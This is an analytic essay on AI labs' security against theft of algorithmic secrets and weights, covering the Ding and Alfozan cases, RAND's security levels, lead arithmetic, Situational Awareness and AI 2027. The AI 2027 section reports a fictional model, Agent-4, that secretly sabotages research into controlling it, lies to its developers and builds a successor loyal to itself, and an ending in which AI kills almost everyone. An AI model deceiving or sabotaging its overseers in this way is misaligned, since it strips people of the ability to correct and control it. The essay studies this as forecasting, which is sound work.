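Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reported that Ding's lawyers argued at trial that the documents weren't trade secrets and that the case treated Google's staff rules as criminal law. In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August, because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. The evidence suggested only "an intent to make money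 off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

The theft convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is pursuing an appeal.

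The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. If so, the theft reflects badly on Google's defences. The Justice Department's indictment lists guards, cameras and badge checks among them, yet the thief got past these and the monitoring software for more than a year and a half. He gave himself away by advertising, which a professional spy would not do. The case also suggests that a state may not need to recruit anyone, since people hoping to get rich may bring it the material themselves.

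### A lawsuit and a hidden recorder

American AI companies also accuse each other of taking secrets. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files before accepting a job at OpenAI. A month later xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI's staff to obtain its secrets. OpenAI said it had no interest in other companies' secrets. Such suits work best when somebody copied files, because copying leaves a record. A company can also sue over secrets that a former employee only remembers, but it has much less evidence.

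In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, on a charge of secretly recording conversations. OpenAI's staff had found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged in behind the television in an executive meeting room. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports that the recorder's circuit board sells for $13.99, and that people used the room to discuss OpenAI's research, products and dealings with governments.

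Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and will stand trial on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, 2026). Prosecutors say he was often in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, but they have not charged him with espionage. The defence says prosecutors admit they have found no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets, but prosecutors reply that their investigation isn't finished (Bot Mutiny, *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*, 2026). A judge has allowed his release on a $1 million bond.

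ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. That statement doesn't cover what people said in the room, and OpenAI couldn't read the recorder's encrypted memory card. If Dean is right about how compact insights are, an executive could read a month's most important ones aloud in a minute or two.

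### What makes an insight leak

RAND's 2026 report on protecting algorithmic insights describes four properties that affect how easily an insight leaks, including its size, access and medium. Size is the most obvious. An employee can memorise a trick that takes a few sentences to explain, but a training system of tens of thousands of lines of code has to be taken as files, as Google's documents were. Access is the number of people who need the insight for their work, any of whom a rival could approach. The medium is where the insight is kept. A training recipe may exist as code, as a document and in its developers' memories, and a thief needs only one of these.

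The remaining property is observability, which is how much an outsider can learn from the product. A subtle change to training may leave no visible trace, but anyone could see that models which reason at length before answering do better, and competitors could then look for ways to build such models.

An insight's value to a thief also depends on its transferability and shelf life. A transferable insight works on many kinds of model and hardware, so the thief can use it in its own systems. Shelf life is how long the insight gives an advantage before something better replaces it or somebody else discovers it. RAND gives a range of weeks to years.

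RAND found no strong correlation between how valuable a company's insights are and how hard they are to steal. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, was extremely valuable and simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Its simplicity was part of its value, because other researchers could apply it to almost anything.

### Forty-four ways in

RAND consulted 20 experts for the report, half of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. It identified 44 attack vectors, 38 of them from its earlier work on model weights. The six new ones include getting employees to reveal secrets in conversation, approaching former employees, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

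The experts rated human channels as highly feasible for every class of attacker, down to an amateur with a few days and $1,000. They worried most about employees who unintentionally give something away in casual conversation or a conference talk. A newer risk is that an AI coding assistant that can read a company's whole codebase may show employees work they don't have permission to see.

These ratings are less precise than they look. The experts answered yes or no for each attack, and RAND converted the totals to a five-point scale. A high score therefore means most of them thought the attack feasible, not that it usually works. Only one of the 20 was an expert in AI research, so the panel probably knew more about how secrets leak than about how much keeping them would burden researchers.

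RAND's insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) match the five attacker classes in its framework for securing model weights. To protect its insights, a company must first protect its weights to an appropriate level, because weights can reveal some of the methods behind them.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it adds | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Monitoring of important devices, private test copies of models | Minimal |
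| ISL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Sharing of sensitive work only with teams that need it, exit procedures | Minimal |
| ISL3 | Criminal groups, insiders | Formal compartments, no personal devices, monitoring of staff behaviour | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Standard operations by leading states | Encryption between compartments, isolated networks, soundproof rooms, travel rules | Changes how the company works |
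| ISL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No one in more than one top compartment, no remote work, living quarters on site | Severe |

ISL3 is the level meant to stop a dishonest employee. Its measures include limits on copying and pasting and monitoring for unusual behaviour, which might have caught Ding. But most of the measures that would defeat a hidden recorder, such as a ban on outside devices in sensitive areas and scans for unexpected gadgets and radio signals, appear only at ISL4. Any employee can afford a $14 circuit board, so a company worried about insiders may want to adopt some ISL4 measures early.

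### Compartments and their cost

Compartmentalisation means dividing secret work into parts and letting each person see only the parts they need. RAND treats it as the central principle for protecting insights, because a company can't lock up what hundreds of people already know, but it can limit how many people learn it.

At ISL2, compartmentalization is an informal habit of sharing sensitive results only with the teams that need them. At ISL3, each compartment has a written list of members, its own non-disclosure agreement and often a codeword, and the company monitors what passes between compartments. At ISL4, the computers enforce the boundaries, so even an administrator in one compartment can't open another's files. A spy who got a job at the company would learn about only one area. At ISL5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

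Compartments could greatly reduce the number of people who leave a company knowing a given secret. Dean estimates that around a thousand employees have fairly broad access. If a tenth of staff leave each year, about eight people who know the secret leave every month. With a compartment of 30 people, one leaves every four months. Not everyone who leaves talks, so the secret may last much longer than four months.

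RAND acknowledges that a ban on working across compartments is particularly hard on AI researchers, because progress often comes from combining ideas from different areas. A team that can't see its colleagues' results may also spend weeks repeating an experiment that has already failed elsewhere in the company. At ISL4 the company bans AI coding assistants that run on outside servers, reviews what employees publish and requires them to report relationships. Researchers who can easily find work elsewhere may not put up with this, and if they leave for competitors, they would take with them the know-how that the security programme was meant to protect.

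RAND's experts argued about these measures more than about almost anything else. Both sides accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether protecting the insights was worth the expense. That depends on how large an advantage secrets can provide.

### How far ahead secrets can put a leader

According to RAND, the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Better algorithms therefore made the same chips nearly three times as effective each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year.

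Suppose the leader's algorithms improve g-fold a year and its secrets leak after t years. A rival that discovers nothing itself, but uses each secret as soon as it leaks, has the algorithms the leader had t years ago. The leader's algorithms are then better by a factor of g to the power t. That advantage can't grow further, because after the first t years old secrets leak as fast as the leader discovers new ones.

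| How long secrets last | Cap if algorithms improve threefold a year | Cap if they improve sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 9 | 36 |
| 12 months | 3 | 6 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.6 |

A cap of 1.7 means the rival needs 1.7 times as many chips to match the leader. If the rival takes two months to put a stolen idea to use, those two months count as part of t. The rival's own discoveries reduce the leader's advantage further.

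If secrets last six months and improvement is threefold a year, the leader is 1.7 times ahead after six months and still 1.7 times ahead after two years. With perfect secrecy, it would be nine times ahead after two years, but no single leak accounts for the difference.

Aschenbrenner's estimate that American secrets would be worth 10 to 100 times more computing power seems high by this standard. With threefold improvement a year, secrets would have to last 25 months to be worth a factor of 10 and more than four years to be worth a factor of 100. With sixfold improvement a year, they would have to last 15 and 31 months. Ord expects key ideas to leak within two months to two years, so the lower end of Aschenbrenner's range is possible and the upper end is unlikely.

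We can also express the cap as a lead in months. RAND reports that the computing power used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold. Secrets that last a year then give it a threefold advantage, equal to about five months of its own progress. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the lead is a little over six months. If both sides have equal chips, Anthropic's target of a 12-to-24-month lead would require secrets to last roughly two to five years.

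Chips can make up part of the difference. By RAND's figures, the United States has about 6.4 times China's computing capacity, which the same conversion translates into a lead of six and a half to eight months. If secrets also last a year, the total lead would be about 13 months, just inside Anthropic's range. This estimate is rough because American companies don't pool their chips, but it suggests that a long lead requires both better chips and well-kept secrets.

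By the same formula, compartmentalisation is worth only a limited slowdown in research. If it doubles the time secrets last from six months to a year, it raises the cap on the leader's advantage over the thief as long as research runs at more than half its old speed. With threefold improvement a year and research at three-quarters speed, the cap rises from 1.7 to 2.3. The slowdown does more harm against a rival that does its own research, since that rival keeps its full speed.

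### Leaks that are legal

Most people who leave an AI company break no law. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, largely refuses to enforce agreements that stop employees from joining competitors. A researcher who changes jobs has to leave the files behind but still remembers which approaches worked and which failed.

Every such move hurts a plan that depends on one company's lead. A plan that depends on a country's lead can tolerate researchers moving between American companies, which may even speed up American progress. But each move adds a company that has to keep the secret, and a foreign spy can then target the one with the weakest security. A researcher who moves to China takes the knowledge out of the country directly, and preventing that would require restrictions on travel and employment far beyond what a company can impose.

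Publication spreads insights faster still. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017. In the same year, researchers published reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. RAND uses RLHF to illustrate the value of stealing an insight early. A thief would not have gained a usable model, but could have made every later model it trained much more useful. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who co-wrote the RLHF paper, later left OpenAI and helped to found Anthropic, so the know-how moved with people even though anyone could read about it.

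Companies now publish less, but they can't stop others from publishing. Published research helps the leader and its rivals equally, so only the secret part of algorithmic progress counts towards the cap. Suppose algorithms improve threefold a year. If half of that progress, measured in doublings, comes from published work, secrets that last a year give a lead of 1.7 times instead of 3.

Rivals also make the same discoveries independently. RAND credits algorithmic innovations and distillation with helping DeepSeek match some leading American models on several benchmarks with far less computing power. DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million covered only the final run, not the earlier research. A developer with few chips has a strong reason to look for efficient methods, so export controls may encourage some of the discoveries that secrecy is supposed to delay.

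If a typical secret would take a year on average to leak and a year on average for a rival to rediscover, it would stay secret for about six months on average, assuming that both happen at random and at a steady rate. A company that stopped every leak would double that to a year, but further security couldn't extend it because rivals would still rediscover the secret. In this example, perfect security raises the cap from 1.7 to 3 with threefold annual improvement, or from 2.4 to 6 with sixfold.

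### Letting insights spread

Since secrets leak anyway and are expensive to keep, a company might reasonably decide to put little effort into protecting them. Brundage reached roughly this conclusion about most algorithmic secrets. Openness also lets outside researchers find mistakes in published methods, and a technique that improves medical reasoning does more good if more people use it. RAND takes no position on which insights a company should protect, and calls the question of whether broad improvements should spread "highly contested".

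The case for secrecy is stronger for techniques applied after a model's main training. These are often cheap, so a small group could use them to make a freely available model more capable without training one itself. If such a technique made it easier to develop weapons, the shortage of chips that holds back a state's AI programme would do little to stop the group. Secrecy is also more worthwhile for an insight that few people need to know, that outsiders can't infer from the product, and that a rival would take years to find. A company could strictly limit who knows a handful of these insights and leave the rest of its research as it is. But it would have to choose them before it knew how valuable each one was, and some of the most important ideas in the field looked modest at first.

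Safety methods are the clearest candidates for sharing, but they are hard to separate from the rest of a developer's research know-how. RLHF, for example, helps developers make a model do what people want and also makes the model a far better product. A leader that shares such a method with rivals makes their models safer but gives up some of its lead.

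## Situational Awareness (2024)

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) argues that the United States must stay well ahead of China in AI, use part of its lead to make superintelligence safe, and then set the terms on which other countries share in it. He admits more plainly than most people who propose such plans that theft would ruin the plan. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a 2024 interview by Dwarkesh Patel, he described the deal he hopes to reach with China and added, "The only way this is possible is if we lock it down."

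Aschenbrenner wants a lead of about two years. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and, in the version he gave Patel, a limit on its computing power relative to America's. China has a reason to agree only if it knows it is losing, which would not be the case if it had just stolen the leading model.

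Aschenbrenner expects the American government to run the final stage of AI development through what he calls The Project. The leading companies would merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture with cloud providers and the government, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. Allied democracies would pool their resources, as Britain and the United States did for the atomic bomb. He offers this mainly as a forecast, though he also thinks nothing else would work.

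### Secrets now, weights later

Aschenbrenner sets different deadlines for protecting model weights and algorithmic secrets in "Lock down the labs", the security chapter of Situational Awareness.

*Situational Awareness* argues that model weights weren't yet worth much to a thief in 2024, but that protecting them takes years. Data centres need different designs, chips need new security features, and engineers have to test and improve both several times. A developer that started too late would have to choose between continuing without adequate security, which would hand the model to China, and pausing until its defences were ready, which could use up the lead.

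*Situational Awareness* argued that protecting algorithmic secrets was already urgent because companies were discovering the methods that later models would use. Aschenbrenner thought developers would soon run out of text to train on. Getting past this "data wall" would take a new approach, probably involving reinforcement learning, and Chinese developers would be stuck without it. He predicted that American companies would leak such breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months.

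Aschenbrenner argues that a thief could use a stolen secret, though some people doubt this would work without the experience behind it. He says Chinese engineers already have the practical skill to run large training jobs, and that an hour's call would be enough to pass on the recipe. He has turned out to be right about the engineers, since Chinese companies have trained models only months behind America's best.

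Aschenbrenner's historical evidence that secrecy works comes from 1940, when the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite would work in a nuclear reactor and reluctantly agreed not to publish. A German physicist soon measured graphite wrongly, had no published result to check against, and the German project turned to heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner thinks this doomed the project. But secrecy helped there because the Germans had made a mistake, and it did much less against the Soviet Union, which had spies.

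### His verdict on the companies

Aschenbrenner judged in 2024 that security at AI companies was not much better than at a random startup. Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security, rated itself at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4. By his reading, keeping out North Korea requires level 3, and having any chance of keeping out the most capable states requires level 4. He wrote that thousands of people across the companies had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks, and that some of them discussed those secrets at parties.

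Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI, but some of his other claims came from friends and rumours. He also had a grievance against the company. He told Patel that OpenAI had formally warned him for giving the board his security memo, and later cited the memo as the reason it fired him instead of warning him again. OpenAI denies that the memo led to his firing. Later assessments mostly support his verdict, since they put OpenAI and Anthropic at only about SL3 after two more years of work.

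Aschenbrenner didn't think the problem was hopeless. He argued that perhaps only dozens of people at a company need the details of any one breakthrough, so the company could vet and monitor them closely. He also pointed to trading firms, which keep secrets for years even though an employee could give them away in an hour's conversation. But trading firms mostly hide their secrets from each other rather than from a foreign intelligence service. Aschenbrenner's answer is that China wasn't yet trying its hardest, so American companies only had to improve their security faster than Chinese espionage intensified. This is difficult because a company can't see how hard the spies are trying.

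### Why he wants the government involved

Aschenbrenner thinks companies will need the government's help once China makes stealing a model its top priority. He wants data centres to have no outside connections and military-style guards, and researchers to work in rooms built for handling secret intelligence. A company can't threaten leakers with prison, and it lacks the National Security Agency's knowledge of how states attack. He cites an unnamed security expert's estimate that China could probably still steal the weights after a private crash programme, and that only something like a government project would bring the chance below 10 percent.

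RAND agrees that companies would probably need the government's help to reach SL5, but the SL5 Task Force, which Thiergart co-leads, wants companies to be able to adopt it themselves. Companies may need the government's expertise and its best hackers without needing it to take charge.

A government takeover wouldn't by itself make the work secure. When Patel said he saw no reason to expect that it would, Aschenbrenner replied, "The government's the only one who does this stuff." That answer is weak, since his own chapter says foreign spies stole 22 million security clearance files from the American government, and spies also stole secrets from the wartime bomb project, which the government ran. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including people who had run hacking campaigns for states, warns that setting up and securing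 a national project wouldn't be easy.

A merger would make security easier by reducing the number of researchers to watch from thousands to a few hundred. But a spy inside the merged project could reach what several companies know, unless strict compartments prevented it. Patel also doubted that combining teams with different methods would speed up American research. Aschenbrenner pointed out that Google's merger of its two AI laboratories was messy but worked. If the national project set progress back six months, it would use up roughly the whole current American lead.

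Patel also worried that a plan to stop a top-down authoritarian system from winning would put superintelligence under a top-down government project. Aschenbrenner would rather rely on Congress, the courts and the constitution than on a company's chief executive, because these checks already restrain an army capable of seizing power.

### The forecasts so far

Several of Aschenbrenner's forecasts had dates attached.

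| Forecast in June 2024 | When | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Key breakthroughs leak to China | By mid-2025 to mid-2026 | China has comparable methods, but there is no public proof of theft |
| A government project is under way | Late 2026 to 2028 | Private companies still lead the work |
| AI research speeds up explosively | 2028 to 2029 | Not yet due |
| Superintelligence exists | By 2030 | Aschenbrenner now says 2028 |

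China obtained the breakthrough sooner than Aschenbrenner predicted. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, which was much like the advance he had in mind. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way, and published its method. Nobody has shown that DeepSeek stole anything to build it. OpenAI had already demonstrated that the approach worked, and DeepSeek's engineers could have found the rest themselves.

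Patel had raised this possibility in the interview. Inventors often reach the same idea at about the same time, and reinforcement learning was an obvious next step. Aschenbrenner answered that the United States would be two years ahead if it locked down its companies. That looks optimistic, because by the earlier conversion of chips and secrets into months, a two-year lead would require secrets to last about three years, even with America's present advantage in chips. DeepSeek needed four months from o1's release, though OpenAI had presumably had the idea for longer.

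He was more accurate in expecting that secrets would add little to the lead without better security. By the same conversion, the American advantage in chips alone would give a lead of six and a half to eight months, and most estimates of the actual gap are no larger. Theft could explain why secrets seem to add so little, but so could distillation, published research and independent discovery, which tighter security would do little to prevent.

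Most of the evidence for theft is assumption by well-placed people. Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who supposed that China was downloading all American AI research every night. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, told Rodriguez that security staff at the companies had told him, "Of course we're probably penetrated by the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] already". The staff are better placed to know than an investor, but "probably" suggests that they have not confirmed it either.

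The government project isn't overdue, since Aschenbrenner allowed until 2028. In a step towards it, a commission that advises Congress on China has called for a "Manhattan Project" for human-level AI. But in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) described Anthropic and OpenAI as still racing each other. Aschenbrenner thought the discovery of Chinese spies inside the companies would probably help to trigger a government takeover, and no such discovery has become public.

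The rest of the schedule depends on how fast AI improves. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the forecast of human-level AI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Kokotajlo now gives about a 50 percent chance that the companies will have automated AI research by the end of 2028. Aschenbrenner has become more confident. Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, reports on a letter he sent to his hedge fund's investors in November. The fund, also called Situational Awareness, is betting on Anthropic, so he has a financial stake in rapid progress. If superintelligence does arrive in 2028, the years of preparation he asked for have mostly gone.

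### Starting the race it fears

In *Against Aschenbrenner*, Deogin (2024) rejects Aschenbrenner's claim to be mainly describing what will happen, and argues that telling officials superintelligence is a matter of national survival makes a dangerous race more likely. Deogin draws on the scholar Nathan Sears, who argued that twentieth-century governments failed to remove threats to humanity because they put national security ahead of everyone's security.

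It is hard to know how much difference the essay series made. The United States had restricted chip exports to China before Aschenbrenner wrote it, so he didn't start the competition, though he may have sped it up. He told Patel that he probably wouldn't have spoken out if the companies had been secure against ordinary espionage, because he didn't want to alert China further.

A more serious problem arises if the plan succeeds. *Please Don't Win the AI Race* observes that the Soviet Union was safe however far it fell behind, because it could always retaliate with nuclear weapons. An American superintelligence could take that protection away from China, and China might go to extremes to prevent this. Aschenbrenner largely agrees. He expects superintelligence to be able to find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces, and he thinks both sides will be strongly tempted to strike first.

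When Patel asked why China wouldn't invade Taiwan or blow up an American data centre, Aschenbrenner said the United States would probably have to protect its data centres by threatening nuclear retaliation, which he called "a terrible option". He would offer China a deal when America is clearly about to win, but that is also when China has most reason to attack. Better security might add to the temptation, since a rival that can't steal the model has fewer ways to keep up. Patel also asked how China could trust the American promises. Aschenbrenner said that AI systems would help to enforce them, but that won't reassure a government that fears those systems.

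This danger, like his case against an early treaty, depends on a short lead being decisive. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* traces the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined a decisive strategic advantage as one large enough for "complete world domination". Aschenbrenner's example is the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours. He thinks superintelligence could produce a comparable advantage within a few years. If factories and armies change more slowly than that, a stolen model would do less damage and governments would have longer to negotiate.

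### The cost to safety research

*Implications of the AI security gap* warns that strict security also slows the safety work that the lead is supposed to make possible. Besides his point about keeping 90 percent of the speed and all of the secrets, Aschenbrenner argues that the government will eventually impose strict security anyway, and that companies will lose less time by tightening it gradually than by doing it all at once. Neither argument addresses safety research specifically, which might slow down more than other work.

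Security can be worth having even if it greatly slows safety research, as long as theft is likely enough. In the earlier example, the leader could stop for 24 months if nobody stole its model and for 6 months if somebody did. If security prevents the theft but halves the speed of safety research, the leader gets 12 months' worth of work done in the 24 months. When the chance of theft is above two-thirds, that is more than the leader could expect without the security. If security slows safety research by only a tenth, the chance of theft only has to be above about 13 percent. Aschenbrenner considers theft close to certain at companies that don't improve their security, so on his view security is worth having in either case.

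## The AI 2027 scenario (2025)

Aschenbrenner warned that theft would ruin his plan, but he didn't work out how a theft would change the leader's choices. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) do this month by month in *AI 2027*. In their scenario, China steals the leading American company's best model in February 2027. That autumn, the company finds signs that a newer model is working against it and has to decide whether to stop using that model while its Chinese rival is only two months behind.

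AI 2027 is a forecast told as a story, based on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The story includes the theft because its authors thought it likely, so it is not evidence that one will happen. But it gives numbers for almost every step, which readers can check against each other and against events.

### From six months to two

The American leader is a fictional company called OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent. Kokotajlo and colleagues use a multiplier to describe how much AI speeds up each company's research. A company with a multiplier of 2 improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in two weeks without AI.

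In mid-2026, China has about 12 percent of the world's computing power for AI, and DeepCent is six months behind OpenBrain. Chinese intelligence already obtains algorithmic secrets routinely. The weights are much harder to get, and the agencies think they could steal them perhaps once, because OpenBrain would notice and strengthen its defences. They decide to wait for a better model rather than take Agent-1, which makes OpenBrain's research 50 percent faster, even though the better model may be too well protected to steal.

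In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has Agent-2 by January 2027. The model triples the pace of OpenBrain's research, and the company keeps it for internal use. Only about 200 employees and 50 officials know what it can do, but several of them are spies, often because China has coerced them. In February, China steals the weights with an insider's help, and the active part of the operation takes less than two hours. OpenBrain's monitoring detects the unusual transfer but doesn't prevent the theft. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little damage because China has moved 40 percent of its AI computing power to an isolated site.

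The table combines the leads in the story with the multipliers in Dean's security forecast.

| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's multiplier | OpenBrain's lead (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2 | 1.5 | About 6 |
| April 2027, after the theft | 5 | 4 | 2 to 3 |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | 2 |
| Late 2027, race ending | 1,000 | 200 | 3 |
| February 2028, slowdown ending | 200 | 150 | Small |

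The theft moves DeepCent forward by about four months but doesn't let it keep up. Its multiplier falls from four-fifths of OpenBrain's in April to two-fifths in August. By then OpenBrain has 20 percent of the world's AI computing power and DeepCent has 10 percent. Kokotajlo and colleagues put DeepCent's overall pace at half of OpenBrain's, mainly because it has less computing power.

Two months is also a bigger technical gap in August than it would have been a year earlier. With a multiplier of 25, OpenBrain makes more than four years' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress in that time. A thief that needs a month to get a stolen model running therefore falls much further behind than it would have at the old pace.

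### What two months can pay for

In September, tests suggest that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, is secretly sabotaging research into how to control it. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and go back to its predecessor. The evidence is circumstantial, and the main argument against stopping is that DeepCent is just two months behind. A committee of company leaders and government officials votes on whether to stop in October, and the scenario then splits into two endings.

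In the race ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4, which designs a successor loyal to Agent-4. By November the lead has grown to three months, and China offers unprecedented concessions in return for a mutual pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" He agrees, and in 2030 AI systems kill almost everyone.

This ending weakens the case that theft causes the disaster. In October the committee thinks the lead is too short to spend on safety, and a month later OpenBrain's leaders think the lead is too valuable to give up. People who reason like this might also have refused to pause with a six-month lead.

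In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 the other way. OpenBrain brings in outside experts, confirms that Agent-4 has been lying and shuts it down. It builds a weaker model, Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1 speeds up research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4, and DeepCent has caught up by December.

A company with a two-month lead over a rival at half its speed should be able to stop for four months, by the arithmetic used earlier. OpenBrain's lead lasts only about two months because the company gives up its best model as well as slowing down. With its original six-month lead, OpenBrain could have stopped for 12 months by the same arithmetic, and probably longer, since DeepCent would have been slower without Agent-2.

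OpenBrain recovers because the United States has more chips. The President uses emergency powers to shut down the AI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent, five times DeepCent's, and by February 2028 it is slightly ahead again with a model it has better reason to trust. This supports the argument that a theft leaves the leader with only its advantage in chips. But the recovery depends on the five companies' leaders cooperating, in return for places in the merged project, and on the government completing the merger within weeks.

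Humans stay in control in this ending, though *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* calls the result an irreversible concentration of power. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't recommend either course.

### The security forecast

Dean split RAND's security levels into one scale for weights and another for secrets. A company reaches a given weights level if it has a 95 percent chance of preventing the matching class of attacker from stealing its best model in under two months. For secrets, it must have the same chance of preventing the attacker from getting more than 1 kilobyte of the month's 10 most important kilobytes. Because the weights scale has a time limit, a company can reach a high level by slowing the theft, even if it can't keep the attacker out.

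| Date | OpenBrain's level for weights | OpenBrain's level for secrets | Employees with access to key secrets | Of these, leaking to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2 | 1 | 1,000 | 5 |
| December 2025 | 2 | 2 | 1,500 | 10 |
| December 2026 | 3 | 2 | 2,000 | 20 |
| April 2027 | 3 | 3 | 300 | 3 |
| August 2027 | 4 | 3 | 200 | 1 |
| December 2027 | 5 | 5 | 100 | 0 |

The starting rate of one compromised employee in 200 is based on Dean's estimate that about the same share of the Manhattan Project's thousand most important staff were spies. OpenBrain removes spies largely by ending access to its secrets for 95 percent of the employees who had it, which it can do once AI does most of the research. The government helps by vetting and wiretapping those who remain, and it catches the last spy in August.

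Protection of secrets then improves by two levels in four months, the steepest rise in the table. Dean's table has secrets at level 5 in December 2027, but his text puts this in 2028, after another three to six months of relocating researchers, isolating networks and having superhuman AI watch for leaks.

Security specialists whom Dean polled were less hopeful. At a workshop in November 2024, 21 of 27 (78 percent) agreed that a state would most likely steal a leading model from an American company before 2030. Seventeen thought no company would reach SL5 for its weights without legal pressure and government help. In January 2025, a group of about ten estimated the probabilities of events relevant to the scenario.

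| Event | Poll estimate | What the forecast assumes |
|---|---|---|
| At least one spy or coerced person among 200 top researchers in a US government project | 51% | One, until August 2027 |
| The same in a Chinese government project | 32% | None by August 2027 |
| Washington learns of a 2027 weight theft within a month | 47% | It does |
| After learning of a theft, Washington gets security to SL5 within six months | 33% | It takes about 12 months |
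| A data centre the size of OpenAI's planned Stargate meets SL5 before 2028 | 42% | OpenBrain reaches it for weights |

Dean assumes that the US government discovers the theft quickly and that SL5 arrives by 2028, although the group thought each was slightly less likely than not. He reasons that AI improves faster and the government is more involved in the scenario than the group may have expected. This is a fair way to write one coherent story, but it means the United States recovers from the theft more successfully than the poll alone would suggest.

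### Why China steals only once

OpenBrain makes two more important models in 2027 before its security reaches level 5, and China steals neither. The main reason is a quick fix that closes many of the fast connections out of OpenBrain's data centres by May. Agent-3 is about 10 terabytes, so a theft like the first would now take more than three months.

One of the scenario's writers later told readers that the choice between one theft and several had been a toss-up. He said a second theft would be harder and would also gain China less, because China stays only two to three months behind through 2027. A model that takes three months to copy is three months out of date when it arrives, so if DeepCent is two months behind by then, it already has a better model of its own.

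This reasoning holds only if the theft takes three months. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that the fix wouldn't guarantee protection against a top-priority Chinese operation, but they assume American intelligence would notice the preparations. That is a lot to assume, since in the same scenario American intelligence misses the preparations for the first theft and doesn't find the last spy until August.

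The fix also becomes less effective as models get smaller. Dean expects OpenBrain's best model to shrink from 10 terabytes in April to 5 in December, because better algorithms need fewer stored numbers. At a rate that moves 10 terabytes in three months, copying 5 would take six weeks. OpenBrain would have to keep lowering the data rate of its connections for a theft to take as long as before.

A second theft would matter most in the autumn. If China obtained Agent-4 in September and needed a month to run it, OpenBrain would enter the October vote with a lead of about one month instead of two. The committee's more cautious members would then have even more trouble winning a majority.

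### Disputes over the forecast

Someone who commented on a draft objected that the security forecast ignores distillation. DeepCent could train its own model on another model's answers, and so copy the abilities that model gained from reinforcement learning without stealing its weights. The commenter now thinks China would probably steal the later training of Agent-3 or Agent-4, and probably the full weights too, because models are getting smaller and easier to compress. Distillation matters less if more of a model's ability comes from its initial training on text, which is harder to copy from answers.

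OpenBrain limits what rivals can distil by keeping its strongest models internal. But in July it releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of Agent-3 that is still better than the typical OpenBrain employee. Chinese companies have distilled American models sold to the public, so DeepCent would have good reason to distil this one. Yet in August China's leaders conclude that they will have to train their own models from then on, which overlooks the possibility of benefiting from OpenBrain's models without stealing them.

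Sabotage could change the story more. Dean forecasts that by December 2027 American cyberattacks slow DeepCent by 40 percent, while Chinese attacks slow OpenBrain by 5 percent. But the writer who explained the single theft also said that the team had assumed the two sides' efforts would roughly cancel out, and that it was quite uncertain whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage. If attackers do, both projects might slow greatly, and DeepCent could limit OpenBrain's lead by disrupting its research without stealing anything.

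Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's authors, suggests in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that China might also consider bombing American data centres if the United States is on track to reach superintelligence three months ahead. In the best case, he adds, this danger would push both sides towards a deal.

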